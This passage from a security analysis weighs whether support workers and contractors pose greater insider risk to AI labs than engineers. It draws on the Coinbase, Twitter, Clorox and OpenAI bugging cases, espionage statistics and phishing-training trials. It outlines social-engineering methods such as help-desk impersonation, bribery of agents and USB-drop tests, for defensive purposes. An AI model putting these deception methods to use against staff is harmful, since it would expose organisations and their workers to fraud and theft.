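TaskUs said it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and had reported them to the client immediately. It believed that a much broader criminal campaign had recruited them and had also affected other firms serving the same client. If TaskUs is right, Coinbase could not have solved the problem by choosing a different supplier.

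Coinbase had some warning. It said in its filing that, in the months before the blackmailer's email, its security monitoring had detected support staff looking at data without a business reason, and that it had dismissed those involved. The company concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the email arrived. Each incident alone would have looked like one dishonest agent whom the system had caught. But several dishonest agents in a few months, perhaps at more than one supplier, should have prompted somebody to ask who was paying them.

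In an amended complaint filed in New York in September 2025, customers allege that the worker in Indore received $200 for each photograph, took as many as 200 on some days and had the details of more than 10,000 customers on her phone. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent and said he expected more arrests.

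### Two deceptions by telephone

Instead of paying a bribe, an attacker can use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information. The attacker can pretend to be the help desk, or an employee who needs its help.

The hackers who attacked Twitter in July 2020 pretended to be the help desk. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates cryptocurrency companies in the state, described the attack in its *Twitter Investigation Report* (2020). The hackers called several employees and offered to fix a problem with the remote-working software. The story was believable because staff had been at home since March and often had such problems. Some employees entered their details on a fake login page.

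The first employee the hackers deceived had no access to the tools that control users' accounts. The hackers used that employee's login to read internal pages and learn more about Twitter's systems, and the next day they targeted employees who did have access. The first victim's limited permissions therefore slowed the attack by about a day.

The hackers took over accounts belonging to Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk, among others, and asked the public for bitcoin. They compromised 130 accounts, posted from 45 of them and collected about $118,000. Coinbase blocked about 5,670 attempted transfers worth about $1.3 million. Without those blocks, the hackers might have made more than ten times as much. Prosecutors described one of the hackers, a 17-year-old, as the mastermind.

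The regulator pointed out that the attack had required no malicious software and no technical flaw. It criticised Twitter for having had no chief information security officer since December 2019, seven months before the attack, and for failing to strengthen its protections when everyone began working from home. Two former employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 employees and contractors had been able to use the internal account tools earlier in 2020. Twitter later cut the number of people with access and began giving staff physical security keys. The keys would have been a strong defence because they respond only to the genuine login page, even when the owner has believed the caller.

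As far as the regulator's account shows, the people who fell for the calls were Twitter's own employees. The case is therefore good evidence of what an attacker can do with a login to a powerful tool, but it doesn't show that contractors are easier to fool.

The Clorox case worked the other way round, if the company's account is right. Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 that disrupted production and left shops short of its goods. Its sales from July to September were 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the outsourcing company that ran its help desk, in a California court.

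Clorox alleges in its complaint against Cognizant that a criminal called the help desk several times, claimed to be unable to log in, and got passwords and the second factor reset without ever having to prove their identity. It quotes recordings in which an agent offers the caller a password. Clorox says it had given Cognizant a procedure for checking callers, and Cognizant had assured it that the agents knew and followed it. The intruder allegedly used the first account to find a second employee, who worked in IT security, and then got into that employee's account the same way. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including about $50 million to repair the damage.

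Cognizant rejects this account. It said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own defences "inept".

Both companies could be partly right. If the recordings are accurate and complete, the agents' conduct was unacceptable under any reading of a help-desk contract. But Cognizant has a point that a reset password should not be enough to stop a manufacturer's production, and how much an intruder could reach with one depended largely on how Clorox had arranged its network. An AI lab also needs separate answers to whether an agent would reset a researcher's account for a stranger and what the stranger could reach before anyone noticed.

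Hanging up and ringing the employee back on a number already on file would probably have defeated the calls that Clorox describes. Resets for accounts with wide powers could also have required a manager's approval. Both checks take time, and help desks often measure their agents by how quickly they close a call. If a client rewards speed and never places test calls to see whether agents check, they may stop checking.

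### Why bribery favours the attacker

Call-centre workers in India typically earn a few hundred dollars a month. At the alleged rate of $200 a photograph, a worker could make a month's pay from two or three photographs, and more in a busy day than many agents earn in several years.

The alleged $200 rate is unlikely to have applied to the whole Coinbase breach, because paying it for each of 69,461 customers would have cost almost $14 million, not far below the $20 million the blackmailer demanded. Perhaps most agents received less, or one photograph often covered several customers. The gang may also have expected to make far more by defrauding customers than by blackmailing the company. The workers were probably paid little compared with what the data was worth to the buyer, which leaves a recruiter plenty of room to raise the offer.

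An AI lab has fewer secrets that can be sold in bulk, but a single secret may be worth more. In the Mythos case, one contractor's login and some leaked information were reportedly enough to reach a model that governments and banks were anxious about. Even the $10,000 budget of RAND's professional opportunist is at least a year's wages for many outsourced workers, so attackers well below the level at which RAND asks labs to prepare for insiders could afford to bribe them.

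Raising wages would help, though probably more by giving workers a job they would be sorry to lose than by outbidding the recruiter. A supplier that doubled an agent's pay from $300 to $600 a month still couldn't match someone offering thousands. Limiting the customer data an agent can open is usually cheaper. An agent who can open a customer's record only while handling that customer's request can't collect 200 records in a day for a stranger.

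Most people approached in this way may well refuse, as the two cleaners in Washington did, but a recruiter needs only one to accept. If, for illustration, one agent in a hundred would take the money, a recruiter who approached a hundred agents separately would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one who would. Recruiters can make hundreds of attempts at a large support centre, whose staff they can contact online, but very few with a cleaning crew of two.

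Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If a tenth of those who refused also reported the offer, the recruiter would prompt about ten reports on average before anyone accepted. The lab would learn of the campaign early if those reports reached it. But an agent will normally report to a team leader at the supplier, who may prefer to handle the matter quietly to keep the client. The lab's contract can require the supplier to pass such reports on.

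Pay explains only part of the pattern. Nobody bribed the Twitter employees, and Clorox doesn't claim that anyone bribed Cognizant's agents. The Mythos contractor reportedly acted out of curiosity. A clearer common factor in the four cases is that each login let its user do too much, or do it too often, before somebody intervened. Moving the work to another country or bringing it in-house would not change that by itself. Coinbase announced a new support centre in the United States after the breach, but American agents can take bribes too, and the Twitter hackers deceived direct employees of an American company.

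Outsourcing makes the warning signs harder to see. When Coinbase's monitoring showed an agent opening records without a reason, the agent's colleagues and manager were at another firm, possibly on another continent. Clorox relied on Cognizant's word that its agents followed the procedure. A supplier can see its staff but often can't see the client's logs. TaskUs could catch a worker with a phone in her hand, but only Coinbase could compare what agents at all its suppliers had looked at.

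## Are support workers a greater risk than engineers?

Many security specialists assume that an attacker will target whoever is checked least. INSA's *New Paper Addresses Identity Gaps in High-Impact Support Roles* (2026), an announcement from an American association for the intelligence industry, argues that the US government rigorously vets people with security clearances, but that many people without them, in IT, finance, administration and other support roles, may never have to prove their identity to a comparable standard. An applicant with forged documents or doctored video could exploit this gap.

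INSA is worried about support staff who can reach source code, sensitive networks or financial data, and it wants identity checks to match each role's access. This is a narrower claim than saying that weak checks make a role dangerous, since an unchecked caterer poses little risk to information they can't access.

"Greater risk" can mean that a typical support worker is more dangerous than a typical engineer, or that a lab's support workers cause more losses as a group than its engineers do. One can be true without the other, because a large group of low-risk people may cause more losses than a small group of high-risk ones.

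### Contractors in the case counts

The British study that people usually cite on this question is the 2013 Insider Data Collection Study by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), NPSA's predecessor. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* explains that the agency analysed insider acts from the UK and overseas to learn how they had happened and what could have prevented them. The study is best known for finding that most of the insiders were permanent employees. CPNI probably didn't leave contractors out by design, since NPSA guidance that draws on the study defines insiders to include contract and agency workers.

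NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* emphasises employees who joined with no malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. This weakens one argument for worrying mainly about support workers, which is that engineers pass stricter checks when they are hired. Those checks offer limited reassurance if engineers can turn against a lab years later.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Herbig compiled the data from published sources for PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. Contractors made up 12 per cent of those who began before 1980, 11 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 21 per cent of those who began between 1990 and 2015. In the most recent group, 27 per cent had scientific or professional jobs and 14 per cent worked in support or administration.

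The share of offenders without a security clearance rose faster, from 18 per cent in the earliest group to 28 and then 43 per cent. This rise does not by itself show that the least-checked people are the weak point, because few of the 62 offenders without a clearance resemble a cleaner who finds a secret on a desk. Herbig recorded how each of them got their information. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access. Sixteen passed on unclassified information, which can still be a crime, and ten relied on their memory of secrets from when they had access. Only five stole classified material.

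One of those five was Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed testimony for government agencies and Congressional committees. In 1985, two months into this badly paid job, he was tearing up old papers when he set aside a stack of classified pages, which he then offered to the Soviet Military Office. The FBI noticed his visits, and he told agents posing as Soviets that he had already handed over more than 40 pages as samples. Jeffries, who wanted $5,000, was sentenced to between three and nine years in prison.

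Jeffries, who had lost a job as an FBI clerk and spent several years in drug rehabilitation, had no clearance. His employer's conduct was worse than his record. The company threw torn-up classified papers into a dumpster in an open alley and lied to government auditors about its procedures. Proper, supervised shredding would have protected those pages from any messenger, whatever his record.

A third set of cases comes from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that keeps a database of insider crimes. *Spotlight On* (Weiland, Moore and colleagues, 2010) found that contractors and temporary staff had committed 34 of the more than 300 crimes in the database, or roughly 10 per cent. Employees of outsourcing firms had committed another 11. The researchers contrasted these numbers with a survey in which senior executives ranked contractors and temporary staff as the greatest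 internal risk.

By 2019 the outsiders' share was somewhat higher. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) gives figures from the same database for "trusted business partners", the outside firms or individuals an organisation has hired and given access to its data or systems. The insider was a partner in 20 per cent of cases, and in 7 per cent it was unknown whether they were. Of these partners, 59 per cent had an outsourcing relationship with the victim, compared with 24 per cent in 2010. The growth of outsourcing may explain the change, but CERT may also have sorted its cases differently, as the Institute warns that its categories and definitions change over time.

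Most of these crimes differ from what an AI lab fears. Of the eight non-technical workers at outsourcing firms in the 2010 study, seven committed fraud, such as inventing insurance claims, and one stole intellectual property. None of the study's eleven outsourced workers sabotaged a computer system. Weiland and colleagues suggest that this may be because such workers are usually off site and lack the necessary privileges. Sabotage accounted for about three quarters of the cases involving technical contractors whom the victim organization had hired individually.

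One theft in the database should still concern a lab. During a lawsuit, a technology company's law firm hired a document-imaging company to copy trade secrets. An overworked employee there unofficially got a student relative to help. The student took some of the secrets and posted them online, and the Software Engineering Institute puts the loss at about $25 million. The student worked for none of the three firms, so nobody had vetted him, and better background checks on the imaging company's staff would not have covered him. The owner of the secrets didn't know he had them. The law firm could have required named people to do the copying in a supervised room.

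### How many contractors were there to begin with?

It is hard to learn much from contractors' share of the cases without knowing how many contractors had access. The 2019 figures, excluding the unknowns, include 20 partner insiders for every 73 direct employees. If partners' staff made up 10 per cent of the people with access, each was about two and a half times as likely as a direct employee to end up in the database. If they made up 20 per cent, the two groups were nearly equally likely to appear there. If they made up 54 per cent, which was contract workers' share of Google's workforce in March 2019, each was less than a quarter as likely as a direct employee to appear there.

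Neither CERT nor Herbig reports what share of the workforce each group made up. Herbig thinks the rise in contractor spies since 1990 probably reflects the government's hiring of contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also increased their share of security clearances. If so, there were more contractor spies because there were more contractors. Permanent employees may likewise have been numerous in the CPNI study because most organisations employed mostly permanent staff.

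The executives in the survey could have been right. If contractors were only 3 per cent of their workforces, a 10 per cent share of the crimes would make the average contractor a much greater risk than the average employee.

Another difficulty is that "contractor" covers very different people. Benjamin Bishop, one of the contractors Herbig describes, was a retired lieutenant colonel who held a top-secret clearance and worked on cyber defence at the US Pacific Command. He gave classified information to a Chinese graduate student he was having an affair with. The government had checked Bishop far more thoroughly than most companies check their researchers. We can learn a lot from his case about contractors with excellent access, but almost nothing about office cleaners.

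### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the prosecution's account in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026). OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025.

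Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. No jury has yet heard the allegations that follow.

Alfozan allegedly was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings there. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, according to the FBI affidavit cited in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Leaders discussed research and product plans there and briefed government officials. Some weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI assistant about meeting rooms and who used them.

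The room had no camera at the time. Other cameras in the building showed him near it on ten days in September, by Gioino's count. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which allegedly filmed him on 5 October entering and checking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room, and security staff searched it and found a second recording board next to his wallet and identification.

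OpenAI dismissed him and told reporters it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

It was also unclear in October whether the device had recorded anything, because OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from its memory card. Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, dozens of them are said to be recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many touching on possible trade secrets. If that is right, the recording began weeks before the device OpenAI found went into the television, and the exposure lasted much longer than the two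 days between that device's installation and discovery.

The case for a foreign connection is much weaker so far. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that in October Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to fly to Saudi Arabia that month.

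On 24 November Tse changed course and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must put up half the money, and three old friends guarantee the rest, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports. Prosecutors opposed the release and objected that the defence was treating their investigation as finished. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Even a conviction would give a lab no good reason to suspect its other Saudi engineers.

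The alleged method needed little of an engineer's official access. Alfozan's job gave him a building badge and an internal assistant that answered questions about rooms. A cleaner or television technician could have planted the same device, and would have had a better excuse for being there. Footage of an engineer near an executive room looked odd once somebody reviewed it, but footage of a cleaner outside the same door every evening would not have. A support worker would be less likely to own such a device or know which meetings mattered, unless a recruiter was helping.

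A rule about who may reserve a room does not keep other people out. A door that opened only for the executives' badges would have helped against an engineer, but less against a cleaner, who needs to get in. Sweeping the room for devices before sensitive meetings helps against both. Asking the people who clean and maintain the room to report anything unfamiliar plugged into the equipment also helps against both, because few other people look behind the television.

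### Other accusations against AI engineers

In Google's best-known case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly involved with technology companies in China. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

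xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued one of its former engineers in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential material before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Those are one side's claims in a civil suit, and companies that lose staff to a rival have commercial reasons to sue.

Ding could take files because his work gave him access to them, and xAI's complaint describes the same kind of access. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the room was supposedly off limits. An engineer may also rely on guards not checking badges carefully, though. Someone else used Ding's badge, and a guard who knew Ding by sight might have noticed, but it would be hard for guards to recognize everyone in an office with thousands of workers.

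Engineers account for three of the four prominent cases at AI companies. In the fourth, the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, the suspected insider worked for a contractor. None of the four involves a cleaner, guard or caterer. Four cases are too few to support a percentage, particularly as two remain unproven allegations in court and much of the Mythos account comes from an anonymous source.

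### Who gets caught?

Labs can log what engineers do with code and files, so a theft by an engineer may leave evidence, even if nobody reads it for months. A cleaner who photographs a whiteboard leaves no trace in those logs. If the cleaning firm catches the cleaner and keeps the matter quiet, the theft won't appear in databases built from court cases and news reports.

CERT acknowledges that its figures cover only detected incidents, most of which led to legal action. The figures also include only malicious insiders. They would exclude the help-desk agents who allegedly gave an impostor new passwords for Clorox's systems, because those agents meant no harm. Deception may be the most promising way to use a support worker, so leaving it out probably makes these workers look safer than they are.

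Other biases make engineers look safer. A skilled insider knows what the company monitors and how to stay within normal behaviour. An engineer who takes a valuable idea to a rival in their head may commit no provable offence, and their old manager may never find out. Companies may also be more willing to report a temp to the police than to admit that a senior scientist stole from them. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong people. Early reports of the Sumitomo theft blamed cleaners for what a security supervisor had done.

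Amateurs are easier to catch, whatever their job. Jeffries walked into a Soviet office that the FBI was watching. A trained recruiter would have steered him away from it. According to Herbig, about a quarter of the Americans who have begun spying since 1990 were stopped before they had passed anything on.

These sources can't show which group has more undetected cases. At an AI lab, engineers who go undetected probably take more valuable information, because they can tell which ideas are worth taking without anyone's help.

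### RAND's expert ratings

Besides counting past cases, researchers can ask specialists what attackers could do. For their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in May 2025, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The experts' fields were security engineering and AI research, safety, hardware and software security.

The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack method was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They compared attackers' perceived abilities with the perceived strength of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. Follow-up interviews helped clarify the results.

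The experts rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting people or getting them to talk, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Even the lowest class, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, apparently has a realistic chance of success. The other non-technical risks that scored highly came mainly from weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures.

This usefully corrects the idea that only states run human sources, but it doesn't rank support workers above engineers as a risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw particular attention to employees who give away sensitive information by accident, in casual conversation, at social events or in conference talks. Engineers are more likely than cleaners to let slip an insight this way, because they are more likely to understand it and they give more conference talks.

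Because the experts could answer only yes or no, the ratings mostly measure how many of them think an attack is possible. If all twenty experts thought an attack was barely feasible, it would score higher than one that fifteen thought was easy and five thought was impossible. A high score therefore doesn't show that an attack is likely. The panel was also small and made up mostly of technical people, who may know less about how recruiters approach a night guard.

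### An illustrative sum

Even if neither case counts nor experts can settle the question, a rough calculation can show what the answer depends on. The expected number of losses per year is the number of people in a group, multiplied by the yearly chance that any given member is a willing insider, and by the chance that a willing insider can reach a valuable secret. The figures below are invented for illustration.

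| Group | People | Yearly chance that a person is willing | Chance of reaching a secret | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Support workers, little access | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Support workers, loose access | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.20 |

At these rates, engineers would cause a loss about once every seven years. Support workers would cause one every 50 years if they had little access and one every five years if they had loose access. Unlocked rooms and logins that grant too much access can therefore make support workers a greater risk than engineers, even if the workers are no less honest. The two groups pose equal risk when a willing support worker has a 15 per cent chance of reaching a secret.

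An individual engineer is a greater risk than an individual support worker in every row. Even in the last row, a support worker is only 40 per cent as likely as an engineer to cause a loss, and support workers' total risk is higher because there are more of them. If a lab responded by giving every cleaner the same background check as an engineer, it would spend most of its screening budget on the people who individually pose the least risk.

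Support workers whose access is well restricted would remain a smaller risk than engineers even if they were somewhat less honest. If they were twice as likely as engineers to be willing, perhaps because of low pay, they would still cause only 0.04 losses a year. They would match the engineers only if they were seven and a half times as likely to be willing. That is conceivable in a place where a bribe equals several years' wages, but the case counts give no grounds to assume it.

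The engineers' access deserves attention for the same reason. Cutting their chance of reaching a secret from 50 to 40 per cent would prevent 0.03 losses a year, more than support workers cause in total when their access is well restricted. It might also slow the research, an effect the calculation leaves out.

The sum treats every loss as equally bad, although losing a complete set of model weights is far worse than losing a blurred photograph of a planning board. This probably makes engineers look too safe. The sum also counts only willing insiders, which leaves out deceived workers and impostors in borrowed uniforms and probably makes support workers look too safe. Both simplifications could matter more than the exact numbers in the table.

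Averages can also hide large differences in access. An average 2 per cent chance of reaching a secret across 1,000 support workers could mean that each worker has that same small chance. It could also mean that 20 of them, such as help-desk agents and data-centre technicians, can reach a secret whenever they like and the other 980 can't reach any. Both cases give 0.02 expected losses if insiders turn up at random, but a recruiter would spend the whole budget on the 20 with access.

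## How easily are workers deceived, and does training help?

The sum above leaves out workers who fall for a deception. A few researchers have staged harmless deceptions and counted how many people complied.

### Keys and laptops at a Dutch university

Jan-Willem Bullée, a researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, had a stranger visit university staff in their offices and ask for their keys. According to *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), 62.5 per cent of staff who had received no warning handed them over, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already been told about social engineering and how to counter it.

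This large difference comes from a small experiment. The face-to-face tests had 162 subjects, according to the abstract of Bullée's thesis, as reproduced by the Dutch fraud advice service Fraudehelpdesk. *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for the British research centre CREST, puts the figure for unwarned subjects at 59 per cent. *Physical location of smart key activators* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2018) reports that 58.6 per cent of 116 employees gave up their keys, with no difference between men and women.

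The 2018 paper's subjects may be largely the same people, so it may not independently confirm the result. Subtracting 116 from 162 leaves 46 warned employees, and 17 out of 46 is 37 per cent, the figure Bullée reports. With groups of that size, the true benefit of the warning could be anywhere from about 5 to 38 percentage points.

Bullée also tested a telephone request to install software. Forty per cent of unwarned staff complied, compared with 17 per cent of warned staff. CREST's summary says the improvement disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the attack. University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) says only that it shrank, and in it Bullée advises repeating the message continually.

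An earlier experiment at Twente is one of the few that involved support workers. Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 staff, supposedly for a user survey, and asked them to chain the machines to their desks and lock their doors. He then sent students to steal them. Half of the 60 attempts succeeded, according to the university's press release, *Stealing for science* (2012). Some succeeded because people had forgotten to lock up. In others, a student talked a cleaner or caretaker into opening the door, or posed as a technician.

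The release doesn't give the number of cleaners who opened a door or the number who refused, so it can't show whether the cleaners were easier to fool than the academics. It does show that the security of a researcher's office depends on everyone who has a key.

*Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) combined similar tests with the theft records of two universities. It concluded that cameras and access control did little to stop thefts and that employee awareness mattered most. But universities let hundreds of outsiders walk in every day, so access control should work better at an AI lab with a staffed entrance.

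### Found drives and held doors

Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues scattered 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois in April 2015 for their study, *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. The drives held harmless files that alerted the researchers when opened. People opened files on 135 of the drives (45 per cent), and someone plugged in the first drive within six minutes.

The paper gives the success rate as 45 to 98 per cent. The upper figure assumes that people plugged in every drive they picked up, which was 98 per cent of the total. But the paper also reports that people returned 36 drives that nobody had connected, so the maximum is about 86 per cent.

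Marking a drive "confidential" made little difference to whether people opened it. A return address seemed to help, since people opened only 29 per cent of drives with one, but this could be chance. Of the 62 people who answered a survey, 42 said they had wanted to return the drive and 11 said they were curious. Some may have overstated their good intentions. On drives containing personal files, 13 people opened a holiday photo first and 14 opened the owner's CV. One respondent used a university computer instead of their own as a precaution.

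Most of those who returned drives were IT staff or administrators who looked after their departments' lost property. Cleaners probably come across more lost property than anyone else at a lab, so it would help if they knew where to take it. But only seven of the survey's respondents were staff of any kind, and 54 were students.

The evidence on tailgating, or following somebody through a secured door, is much weaker. Alcatraz's *Tailgating* (2026) is a survey of 2,000 American adults, and Alcatraz sells access control, so it has a commercial interest in finding a problem. Fifty-three per cent of respondents said they would not hold a secured door for a stranger, but 25 per cent said they would probably let the stranger through if the stranger expected it. Thirty-seven per cent remembered somebody following them through a secured door.

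Unlike Bullée's count of keys, this survey relies on what people say about themselves. The true share who would let a stranger through is probably above 25 per cent, because that is embarrassing to admit and nearly a quarter of respondents weren't confident they would notice.

### Trials of phishing training

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Employers often test their staff with simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This is the only kind of security training that several large trials have tested.

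*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) followed 19,789 full-time employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson. In the fifth, they saw an ordinary error page. On later tests, the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's.

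The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56 per cent of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

One reason for the small effect is that people left most of the lessons unfinished. They completed only 24 per cent and closed between 37 and 51 per cent immediately, depending on the type of lesson. People who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 per cent less likely to fail later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may simply have been more careful, but people who finished a plain web page of advice did no better than those who abandoned it, which suggests that the interactive lessons did teach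 something.

The hospital also required a yearly security course. Staff who had taken it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, which suggests that the course did nothing. The same result would appear if the course's effect lasted all year, but that is unlikely, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that what people learn in such courses fades within one to five months.

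Other large studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed about 14,000 employees of a large organisation for 15 months and found that those who received training did worse than those who received none. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one campaign had a 20 per cent chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else.

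Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that failing a test without consequences may embolden people. Everybody who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. The lesson's design seemed to matter, since the increase largely disappeared when the page explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails.

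Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). Throughout 2024, they tested more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by the same European group. Anyone who failed had to take a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January to about 4.2 per cent in the last quarter.

That would be a worthwhile gain if the training caused it, but every employee was trained, so there is no untrained group for comparison. The companies used 31 different emails, with success rates from zero to 36 per cent, and using emails that were easier to spot later in the year could produce the same fall.

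Tóth and colleagues also say that employees who failed once and took the course were 70 per cent less likely to fail again. The figure seems to be the share who never failed a second time, which doesn't show that the course made them less likely to fail. The average failure rate in the study was 5.1 per cent per email, and nobody received more than ten. If everyone had that chance of failing each of ten emails and learned nothing, about 78 per cent of those who failed would have failed only once.

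Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, as evidence that making the training mandatory does not improve it.

### Why a short warning may do more than a yearly course

Bullée's warning reduced the share of people who gave up their keys by roughly two fifths, while the San Diego lessons made people about a tenth less likely to click. The results aren't strictly comparable, because one study tested a single request in person and the other a series of emails, but there are good reasons to expect a difference of this kind.

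Everyone in Bullée's warned group received the information before the stranger arrived, whereas in San Diego only people who clicked got a lesson, and most of them closed it. A request for a key is also easy to recognise, so a worker can follow a simple rule about it, while spotting a phishing email means judging many small signs that change with every message.

Timing probably matters too. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) notes that vigilance takes mental effort and that people can't keep it up for long. Staff who are trained once a year would have to stay alert for twelve months. In the 2024 trial by Lain and others, staff who got training did no better than staff who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Ho and colleagues infer that training helps mainly by reminding people that the threat exists.

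If so, a cheap reminder might work as well as a course. *Laptop Theft in a University Setting can be Avoided with Warnings* (Nadeem and Junger, 2019) tested a simple sign against leaving laptops unattended and found that such warnings can prevent theft.

An attacker chooses when to attack, and a warning from last month may have worn off by then. A lab can address this by showing the reminder when a request comes in, rather than on a schedule. For example, a help-desk agent could see a prompt to call the employee back each time they open the reset screen. None of these studies tested that, and agents who see the same prompt forty times a day may stop reading it.

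### The workers nobody tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from office workers and students. Bullée's subjects had their own offices. The companies in the study by Tóth and colleagues employed engineers, managers, lawyers and accountants. Ho and colleagues removed temporary workers from their data because inactive accounts would have distorted the failure rate.

The results could overstate or understate how easily support workers are deceived. Many cleaners have no work email, so phishing trials are weak evidence about them. A guard whose job includes challenging strangers may do better than a professor, while a help-desk agent, who handles requests from strangers all day, may do worse.

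New staff seem to be easier to deceive. In the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, newcomers made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of the failures, so they were at least three times as likely to fail as longer-serving colleagues. Bullée found that staff with less than four years' service were more often fooled by email. If that holds for support workers too, the high turnover at many contractors is a weakness in itself, and annual training will miss people who join and leave between sessions.

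Ethical concerns may partly explain why researchers have avoided these workers. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that tests based on deception can upset employees, invade their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. An agency cleaner has more to lose, because a client can send them away without giving a reason. UC San Diego Health promised staff that their results would not affect their jobs. For agency workers, both the lab and the agency would have to make that promise.

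### Who challenges a stranger, and who reports one?

The experiments offer little evidence that people are more likely to obey strangers who seem important. In Bullée's key experiment, the stranger's apparent authority had no significant effect. Tóth and colleagues found that emails invoking authority or urgency worked no better than others. Emails that appealed to the reader's helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company worked better, but both effects were very small.

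Helpfulness also appears in the other experiments. Most of the people who plugged in a drive in Illinois said they were looking for its owner, and Dimkov attributed the success of the laptop thefts to people making an effort to be helpful. This is awkward for support workers, because their employer pays them to help the client's staff.

Bullée's result about authority may not carry over to them either. A university lecturer risks little by refusing a stranger in a suit. An agency guard who holds up one of the lab's executives might lose the posting, whereas a guard who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it. Given those incentives, fear of dismissal probably has some effect, but none of these experiments measured it.

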